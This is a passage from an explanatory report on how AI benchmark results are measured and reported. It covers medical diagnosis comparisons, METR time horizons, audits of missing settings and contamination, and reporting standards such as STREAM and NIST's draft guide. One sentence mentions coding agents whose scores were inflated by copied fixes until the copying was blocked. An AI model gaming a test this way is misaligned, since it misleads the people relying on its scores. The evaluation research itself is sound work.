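Models that had done very well on licensing exams scored between about 30% and 79% on SDBench. Having to ask for information explains at most part of the drop, since the journal's cases are also much harder than exam questions. Still, an exam score alone would have been a poor guide to how well these models investigate a case.

Benchmark makers often don't examine how a score relates to the ability it is supposed to measure. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 papers, only 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Two readers may therefore accept the same score but disagree about what a claim of better "reasoning" means.

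### Who the humans were

A claim of human-level performance compares a model with particular people. When Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA in 2023, experts answering questions in their own field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. A model scoring 50% would have outscored the people from other fields but not the experts.

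The reader therefore needs to know who the people were, how many took part and how the researchers recruited them. Tools and time also matter, because a person without a search engine or enough time may fail a task they handle easily at work. Pay affects effort, since a flat fee per question rewards hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers rewards people who keep trying.

Many benchmarks have no human scores. Only 32.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. In 2025, Wei, Paskov and colleagues assessed 115 human baselines with a checklist covering their design, conduct and reporting, and found shortcomings in the methods. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any differences between the human test and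 the model's. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, adds that people and models should have matching tools and time, and warns against treating one old human score as a fixed measure of human ability.

### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft published new SDBench results in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. The table combines the original 2025 results with the new ones, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

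| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025, physicians without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 points |
| Journal cases, 2026, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Journal cases, 2026, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| More typical emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Much more is public about the physicians in the 2025 experiment. All 21 practised in the US or UK, 17 in primary care and four as hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years. Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that each had 5 to 20 years of experience, but the figures in the paper imply that about a quarter had 24 or more. The physicians had no time limit on a case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which rewards speed. They spent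 an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. Microsoft had banned outside sources because the journal's cases are online and a search might have turned up the answers. The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but when a later experiment allowed references, the physicians' score rose by 14 points, which closed a little under a quarter of the gap.

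They also considered 21 physicians too few for broad conclusions. But chance in the choice of physicians can't explain a gap this large. The best of the 21 scored 41%, so even if all the scores had been close to 0% or 41%, the 95% margin on their average would have been less than 10 points. The kind of doctor is a more serious limit, because a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist, and neither experiment included specialist teams. The answer key also comes from hospitals that eventually diagnosed the patients. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital's staff.

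The 2025 comparison also used different sets of cases for MAI-DxO and the physicians. MAI-DxO scored 85.5% on all 304 cases, while the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent. Microsoft's announcement described these as the same tasks. The mismatch probably didn't make the physicians look worse by comparison, because AI systems tended to score higher on those 56 cases than on the full set.

The choice of cases also limits what the result shows about ordinary patients. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. A habit of looking for rare diseases does little harm on such a test, but in a family doctor's practice it could lead to many needless scans.

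On the more typical emergency cases, the lead was 33 points. A separate *Science* study, reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), found a smaller lead, with an OpenAI model giving a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of real emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The study had only 76 such cases, so an unpaired 95% interval for the gap would be about 12 ± 15 points, though a paired comparison could be more precise. The study tested o1, a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better. It also gave the model only text, whereas doctors treating a patient also have to deal with images, sounds and nonverbal cues, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

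Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described MAI-DxO as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The results support that claim, which specifies both the kind of doctor and the kind of case. The title of Microsoft AI's own post, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests something much broader. Simulated cases can't show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments.

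### METR's time horizon

METR expresses results in human terms in a different way. It has skilled people carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long a person takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

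METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is so high partly because METR had few tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail. Newer models can handle longer tasks, and the best of them had a horizon of 14 hours on AISI's cyber tests at the stricter level of 80% success.

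The hours in a model's time horizon are how long the tasks take a person, though people often read them as how long the model can work on its own. A model may finish a task that takes a person five hours in twenty minutes, or it may run for two days and fail.

Another common mistake is to expect reliable success on tasks of that length. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon for 80% success at only 27 minutes. From those two points, b is about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

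| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The opposite mistake is to treat the horizon as a limit. The last row shows that, by this curve, the model would still complete more than two in five of the tasks that take a person a full working day. An employer who can easily check the results may find that useful, but one who can't may not trust the model with a half-hour task.

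A five-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for five hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people timed on them usually lacked the background knowledge an employee builds up, so an employee might have finished some of the tasks faster.

METR has also changed its set of tasks, so estimates from different versions don't belong on one trend line without an adjustment. Costa compared seven models with estimates from both version 1.0 and version 1.1. A doubling of the horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on version 1.1, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. A trend line that joined the two series would therefore show some acceleration caused by the change in tasks.

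Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on METR's time-horizon work. Costa collected 71 quantitative results of the kind that forecasters use, and 52 came from that work. The collection is not a complete survey, but it shows why several forecasts that agree may not be independent evidence. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, the forecasts will all share the error.

### Test passes and accepted work

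METR's 2026 review put maintainers' acceptance of AI-written fixes about 24 points below the automated score. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects judged 296 AI-written fixes and, as a baseline, human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes.

Maintainers sometimes reject good work because their standards change or their opinions differ. Without that human baseline, METR would have blamed the AI models for these rejections. The gap between passing and acceptance remained after METR adjusted for them.

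The review is good evidence that a SWE-bench score shouldn't be read as the share of a model's work that a project would accept. It is much weaker evidence that a model couldn't produce acceptable work with feedback. Human contributors usually read the comments on a rejected fix and try again, but the models had no chance to do so. The models were also all released in 2025 or earlier, so the review doesn't show what newer ones can do.

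### The Erdős problems

Some mistaken claims don't involve a score. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Many readers took this to mean that the model had produced new proofs.

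GPT-5 had in fact found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and called the announcement a misrepresentation. Weil deleted his post.

The claim was misleading because to "find" a solution can mean to discover it or to locate it in published work, and "unsolved" meant only that a website listed the problems as open. It would have been accurate to say that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that a well-known list still marked as open. This is useful, since old results can be hard to find when they use different terms, but it is a different ability from proving theorems.

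The episode also doesn't show that AI models can't solve such problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The 2025 announcement is still an inferential error despite this later proof, because its only evidence was literature searches.

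### When rankings hold up better than scores

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores are a poor measure of an ability. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. He has studied why they drove progress anyway, and part of his answer is that model rankings can hold even when absolute scores do not.

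The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The original scores were therefore poor forecasts of accuracy on the new photographs, but usually a reliable guide to which model was better.

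Language models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a group of standard tests. A model that leads on one test is therefore likely to lead on another, even if neither test measures exactly what its name suggests.

How likely depends on the size of the lead. Suppose scores on two benchmarks follow bell curves across models and have a correlation of r. If one model leads another by d standard deviations on the first benchmark, the chance that it also leads on the second is

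Φ(r × d/√(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is again the share of the standard bell curve below x. Take a strong correlation of 0.9, and suppose that models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Model A's three-point lead over Model B then gives it a 67% chance of leading on the other test. A ten-point lead would give it a 93% chance.

Strong correlations therefore support claims that one model is generally better than another when the gap is large. They also support the claim that models have improved a great deal over several years, which rests on big differences across many tests. They give little support to the claim that a model is generally better because it has a narrow lead at the top of a leaderboard.

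Rankings also depend on how the models were trained and tested. The ImageNet ranking held because the new test set lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount. Copied fixes affected some coding agents' scores much more than others, and Composer 2.5 lost its lead over Opus 4.6 when Jain blocked the copying. In 2024, Hardt and two colleagues proposed correcting for unequal practice on a type of task by giving every model the same training on it before comparing them.

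A stable ranking of models isn't enough to support a claim that depends on the score itself. "Model A can do 80% of an engineer's tasks" may be false even if Model A is the best model on every coding test. Claims that a model stays below a danger threshold or performs at human level also depend on its absolute level of ability. Correlations between models' scores don't extend to people, either. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has also spent years examining patients, so the exam result is evidence of skills that it doesn't test. A model with the same result may or may not have those skills, and finding out requires testing them directly.

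## How often each error appears in public reports

Each error described so far has well-documented examples, but they don't show how common it is. Several teams have audited large collections of results, papers and model reports. Most of these audits count missing information, and readers can easily mistake that count for a rate of wrong claims.

### Missing information, unsupported inferences and wrong conclusions

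Suppose Model A's developer publishes its 80% score without a confidence interval. The announcement is missing information, although the developer may have calculated an interval. If the developer also says that Model A is better than Model B, and the results can't establish that, the claim is unsupported. It is wrong only if Model A is no better, and showing that would take a larger or fairer test.

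In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) distinguished between these in an audit of a common claim by developers, that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Compression stores a model's numbers with less precision to make the model cheaper to run. Singh collected 17 such claims from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation, using search rules fixed in advance. He excluded one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in the source.

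None of the 16 remaining sources stated in advance the margin that an equivalence test requires, such as "within two points". Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible", and six quoted a measured result. None published item-level results for the tasks behind its claim, although three did so for other tasks.

Singh then calculated whether each evaluation had enough items to show equivalence within two points. He couldn't do this for five claims. Four sources left out the number of items or the original model's score, or showed their main results only as a chart image, and one claim rested on a graded score for image captions, which his method doesn't cover. Of the other 11 claims, ten had enough items. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, though it would have had enough under slightly different assumptions.

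Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and the number of wrong conclusions is unknown. Every source was missing information, but the number with too few items could be from 0 to 6 of 16, depending on the GPTQ paper and the five claims he couldn't assess.

The result also depended on Singh's decisions. His count of claims with too few items went from 1 of 12 to 5, then to 4, and finally to 1 of 11. The higher counts came from treating the largest difference measured in each source as its chosen margin. Singh withdrew the count of 4 ten days after publishing it, because a measured result is not a standard set in the source.

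Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In about 71% of them, the data could not show either a difference or equivalence within two points. Many of these comparisons cover only a small part of a benchmark, such as 198 questions on one subject, so the 71% figure is a poor guide to how often a published claim is based on too few items.

### Missing test settings

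In the largest audit, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of public results from 30 organisations. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether each record gave the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent tests, they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

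At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits.

Some of these gaps come from how the database collects results. Its records come from testing programs, leaderboard pages and volunteers, and it counts a setting as missing if the collected record doesn't include it, even if the evaluator published it elsewhere. A sample record for GPT-4o, for example, lists both the version of the testing software and the platform that ran the model as "unknown". Other blanks may be for settings that didn't apply, since some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature.

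The database had results from both developers and outside evaluators for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' own reports omit the most. That may be true, but developers such as Meta and Google do publish documents about their test methods, so a rate of exactly zero suggests that the collection process misses at least some of what developers disclose.

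The collection process affects another of the audit's headline figures even more clearly. The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for (about three of 28 fields). Much of this documentation comes from benchmark cards, which are descriptions that software compiles from a benchmark's paper and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card, so the median benchmark is one without a card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with cards score 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects how many cards the software has produced, and is weak evidence of how well benchmark makers document their work.

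The 96.5% figure fairly describes this database, but it isn't the share of evaluators who did not disclose their settings. Estimating that share would require taking a random sample of the blanks and looking for each setting in the original documents.

### Results with only one source

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, usually an outside evaluator. Developers provided the only result for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, the highest share for any type of benchmark, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

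This count weights little-known and famous models equally. GPT-5 has results from 19 organisations, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, 41.4% of models have results from at least two organisations. Errors in matching names also inflate the 98.2%. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software identified 77.4% correctly. When it doesn't match two names for the same benchmark, it counts two results that could confirm each other as single reports.

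When several organisations reported a score for the same model on the same metric, the scores often differed. In 94 of 181 such cases (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores were more than 5% of the metric's range apart, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For instance, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Such a gap doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake, because it can arise in several ways:

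- Chance is enough on a short test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.8 points between single runs of one model on AIME'24. Two such runs would differ by more than 5 points about 46% of the time.
- Scoring rules can matter even more. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's output, and its score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.
- Evaluators may handle refusals differently, as they did with Claude Fable 5.
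- The scores may belong to different models. On MMLU-Pro, the database lists 20.9% for Llama 3.2 from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

The 51.9% also comes from a small and unusual part of the database, since the 181 groups make up less than half a percent of all combinations. Of the 166 models with MMLU-Pro results from several organisations, the database flags only 6 for such disagreements. Some of those results use different metrics, which the software doesn't compare. The audit measures only the size of a gap, so it can't show whether developers' scores tend to be higher than outsiders'.

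Reuel and colleagues also report that 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one source disagree, a rate that is easy to confuse with the first. The 181 comparable groups can cover at most 181 of those pairs, so the database apparently had no two scores to compare for most pairs.

Costa's audit of AI forecasts shows a different kind of dependence on one source, because 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. METR's results were likely to dominate because Costa chose the 62 AI systems in the audit in order to compare training computation with METR's time horizons. The 52 results also appear to cover 26 systems, with two time horizons for each, one for 50% success and one for 80%. Counting each of those systems once would reduce METR's share from 73% to 58%.

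The audit gives stronger evidence of a gap in the data. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training computation. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon from METR, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no public estimate of their training computation. A forecast relating the two would therefore rest on seven systems, however many results the database contained.

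### Statistics in benchmark papers

The best evidence on missing statistics comes from academic papers. Bean and colleagues used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This appears to be the source of the 16% that Arawjo cites, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

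The conclusions in the other 84% are not necessarily unsupported. If one model leads another by 30 points on 1,000 items, the lead is real whether or not the paper includes a test. Counting unsupported conclusions would require checking whether each gap was larger than chance would produce.

The experts also had to judge what each paper contained. A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. Agreement may have been higher on whether a paper used statistics, since that is easier to see than whether a definition is contested.

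The 16% figure also doesn't apply to developers' model reports. A benchmark paper introduces a test and usually compares many models on it, while a model report presents one company's product. The developer may have more money for repeated runs and more reason to emphasise a narrow lead.

### What model reports leave out

Audits of model reports are much smaller. Reed and colleagues examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each test with 23 criteria from the STREAM reporting standard. Two analysts assessed most tests independently, and then all three team members settled any disagreements. The team then invited the companies to comment.

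Sixteen of the criteria were each met at least partly by one or more of the three reports. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. They also gave no example questions, which made some scores hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for facts or planning.

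The three companies often left out different information. On a virology test all three used, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. Coverage also varied within a report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Three reports can't establish a rate for the industry. Reed and colleagues found full elicitation details in none of the three, but even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 63% of all reports providing them. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports probably left out more. Stein-Perlman's critique of safety claims covered the same three companies' models, so it isn't a second sample. All three reports predate STREAM.

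A broader audit covers 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025, by developers and by outside organisations such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored each on nine aspects of its reporting, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The results varied greatly by topic:

- Eighteen reports discussed limitations, though most did so only briefly.
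- Seven gave some information about the evaluators' access to the model or their resources, such as computing power and time. None earned full marks for this.
- Four said whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication.
- Three said something about how the organisation selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even these mostly concerned the people who provided human baselines.
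- None explained what would make its findings out of date.

These scores measure what a report discloses, not how well the evaluators did the work. A report that disclosed it had no outside review and explained why would get full marks for review. The sample includes two documents about Llama 3 and two about Gemma 2, so it covers fewer than 20 separate evaluations.

For elicitation, the seven reports out of 20 are a more useful figure than Reed and colleagues' zero out of three, because the sample is larger and includes less detailed reports. But neither audit shows how often the elicitation itself was weak, because a rule-out claim can rest on strong elicitation that the developer didn't describe. Both audits are also out of date, since neither covers a report from 2026.

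### Disclosure of contamination

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked for public information on how much of the test data had been in the training data of 30 models, and found it for nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these, so anyone could check the overlap. For the other five, they had published figures and explained their method.

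The other 21 models were not necessarily contaminated. Zhang and colleagues contacted developers and obtained unpublished information about three more models, which raised the total from nine to 12.

The count is two years old. OpenAI and Anthropic have since mentioned memorised test items in footnotes to the launch posts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but two examples are too few to show whether the overall rate has improved.

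### The best available rate for each error

The table gives the figure that comes closest to a rate for each error.

| Error | Best available rate | What the rate counts | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few items | 1 of 11 compression claims (Singh) | Unsupported inference: too few items to show equivalence within two points | Weak: few claims of one type, and the single case depends on assumptions |
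| Neglect of run-to-run variation | At least 84% of 445 benchmark papers (Bean and colleagues) | Missing information: no uncertainty estimate or test of any kind | Good for academic papers up to 2024; weak for model reports |
| Selective settings or results | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations (Reuel and colleagues) | Missing information: no record of at least one basic setting | Weak: the collection process explains an unknown part |
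| Contamination | 21 of 30 models (Zhang and colleagues) | Missing information: no public data or figures on overlap | Fair for 2024; out of date |
| Faulty grading | 27% to 34% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks (OpenAI) | Broken tasks, whether or not they changed a published conclusion | Good for that benchmark; no rate for benchmarks in general |
| Weak elicitation | 13 of 20 evaluation reports (Staufer and colleagues) | Missing information: nothing about access or resources | Fair for 2023 to early 2025; doesn't measure the elicitation itself |
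| Reading a score as a broad ability | 47% of 445 benchmark papers (Bean and colleagues) | Missing information: no evidence that the test measures the intended ability | Good for academic papers; doesn't count exaggerated claims |

Only Singh's figure measures unsupported inferences, and none of these figures measures how often conclusions are wrong. The figures also can't be ranked against one another. For example, the 96.5% for missing settings doesn't show that selective reporting is more common than contamination, because the two audits counted different things in different kinds of documents.

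The audits described here don't give even approximate rates for several errors. None estimates how often a developer leaves out benchmarks that its model lost, how often contamination reverses a ranking, or how often a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold after evaluators improve their elicitation. Each estimate would require evidence that the public report doesn't contain. To count omitted benchmarks, for example, an auditor would need a list of every test the developer ran.

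Known cases don't show how often each error occurs, because critics tend to write about the most striking ones. A company that announces too high a score also attracts more scrutiny than one that quietly and wrongly concludes its model can't do something. Published examples may therefore underrepresent errors that understate ability relative to those that overstate it.

Developers' corrections are direct evidence that some published statements were wrong. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a correction made two days after the models' release. Anthropic changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. In April, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed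 a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. It also renamed its internal version of a capability index so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public leaderboard.

Counting published corrections would give a misleading error rate, because a company that publishes a changelog would look less reliable than one that leaves its mistakes in place or changes the document without saying so.

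## Reporting standards and what a reader can check from the document alone

A reader who has only Model A's report can check whether its conclusions follow from its numbers and whether it includes the facts those conclusions depend on. Confirming the numbers themselves requires the model, the test items or the records of the runs.

### Ten questions to ask of a published claim

The last column of the table gives the answer that should stop a reader from accepting the claim as worded.

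| Question | Error it detects | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model produced the score? | Selective settings | The tested version differs from the released one, or an undisclosed fallback model did part of the work |
| 2. How many items are there, and does the claim extend beyond them? | Too few items | The lead is smaller than its 95% margin |
| 3. How many complete runs does the score average, and what do the error bars cover? | Neglect of run-to-run variation | A narrow lead comes from one run, or from the best of several |
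| 4. Did all the models have similar tools, effort, attempts and budgets? | Selective settings | Only the developer's model had extra attempts or a harness built for it |
| 5. How many variants, prompts and benchmarks did the developer try? | Selective results | The developer chose the winning setup on the same items it reports |
| 6. Could the model have met the items in training or looked up the answers? | Contamination | The items are public, and the developer reports neither a check nor a score on newer items |
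| 7. Who or what graded the answers, and who checked the grader? | Faulty grading | Nobody compared an AI grader with people, or known faults in the test could account for the lead |
| 8. Which prompts, tools, token budget and safeguards did the test use? | Weak elicitation | A rule-out claim counts refusals as failures, or the score was still rising at the largest budget |
| 9. What result would have led to the opposite conclusion? | A threshold fitted to the result | A rule-out claim has no threshold, or the developer set it after seeing the score |
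| 10. Do the tasks and the human baseline match the words of the claim? | Reading a score as a broad ability | The claim names a job or a group of people that the test did not cover |

When a reader can't answer a question about a claim from the document alone, the claim may still be true, but the reader falls back on a narrower one that the evidence supports, such as "Model A solved 400 of these 500 items."

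Reports often omit information, and how much that matters depends on the claim. Leaving out the number of runs matters a great deal for a three-point lead, but hardly at all for a 30-point one.

A reader can also skip a question if the error it detects would work against the claim. Contamination raises scores, for example, so it can't explain why a model did badly on a hacking test. Question 6, on contamination, therefore matters little for a rule-out claim. Question 7, on grading, matters mainly if the grader rejects correct work, because that would lower the score.

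### GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark

In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a private coding benchmark it did not describe, and that GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The GPT-5.5 result is one of the internal scores that Ganhotra criticised. Many buyers would conclude from these scores that GPT-5.5 is better at software engineering.

Even without the number of tasks, a reader can partly answer Question 2, because the percentages set a lower limit on the number of graded attempts. If every attempt either passes or fails, the smallest total that can produce scores rounding to both 73.1% and 68.5% is 108, with 79 passes for GPT-5.5 and 74 for GPT-5.4. So if OpenAI graded the same number of attempts for each model, it graded at least 108 per model, which could be 108 tasks once each or 27 tasks four times each.

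If OpenAI used 108 tasks with one attempt at each, GPT-5.5's lead would be five tasks, or 4.6 ± 12.1 points in an unpaired comparison. A lead of that size would become statistically significant at about 750 tasks, or at about 270 in a paired comparison if the models disagreed on 15% of the tasks. OpenAI may well have used that many, but a reader can't tell from the document.

Some of the other questions have partial answers:

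- Both models are OpenAI's and the benchmark is private, so the comparison doesn't depend on a score borrowed from a rival's launch post. The two models could still have had different effort levels or tools.
- Secrecy makes it less likely that either model met the tasks on the web. It doesn't rule out training on very similar ones.
- The word "expert" might describe the people who wrote the tasks, the difficulty of the tasks or the standard of the work. Without a human baseline, the name is no evidence that the model performs like an expert.

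OpenAI's figures support the statement "GPT-5.5 solved 73.1% of a private set of coding tasks in our tests, and GPT-5.4 solved 68.5%." They don't support a comparison with other companies' models. To claim that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at such tasks, OpenAI would also need to report the number of tasks and runs, the settings, a check of the grader and a confidence interval for the difference. It could publish all of this without revealing any of the tasks.

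### Four proposals for better reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

- **Threat relevance:** the danger the test relates to, the results that would establish or rule out a capability, and an example item with an answer.
- **Test construction and grading:** the number and type of items, how the developer wrote the grading criteria, and how well graders agree with one another.
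- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get the best performance.
- **Model performance:** average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance:** who the human participants were and how they took the test, or why a human baseline would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, a forecast of near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

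The last category includes facts about the company's release decision that readers can't learn from scores. For example, if staff had one day to interpret the results before release, the tests probably had little influence on the decision.

STREAM's summary checklist has no question about contamination. This omission is minor for claims that a model lacks a capability, but a reader who applies STREAM to the scores in a launch post should add a question about it.

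The US government's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks on any subject, from choosing an evaluation's purpose to reporting its results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it on January 30, 2026, as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who run tests. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond a benchmark's scope. NIST also treats internet access during a test as an especially important choice, because a model may find the answers online.

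Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, and used five runs per task in their own work. They also want anyone publishing a claim to state whether a person will check the model's output, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that works alone.

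The comment period ended on March 31, and the guide still appears to be a draft. NIST's list of announcements in early December 2026 includes no final version. NIST has since begun work on a companion guide to uplift trials, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until February 22, 2027. (SI stands for superintelligence.)

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It gives more detail on elicitation than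 the draft but doesn't cover tests of agents, uplift trials or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still draw the wrong conclusion from a sound score.

Its most specific advice is on question 5. Evaluators should explore a model's behaviour on a handful of items, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and calculate the published score from the remaining 20–30%. The network considers tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

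This split removes the bias but makes the score less precise. On a 500-item test, it leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, which widens the margin of error on a score of 80% from ±3.5 points to between ±6.4 and ±7.8. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark could tune on similar items from another source and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

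The network also separates grading from the way models produce their answers. Graders and scoring rules should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. A reader who finds that a comparison used different prompts should ask what the test was for before rejecting the comparison.

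Ganhotra's proposed audit trail attaches the documentation to the score instead of the model. It is the only one of the four proposals designed around faults in the benchmark itself, such as hidden requirements and leaks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows why such a trail is needed. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so readers couldn't recalculate any model's score on only the tasks OpenAI found sound.

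These proposals overlap enough that a common core is possible. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets out disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluators and describes them as consistent with the NIST and NAAIMES documents.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result holds outside test conditions.

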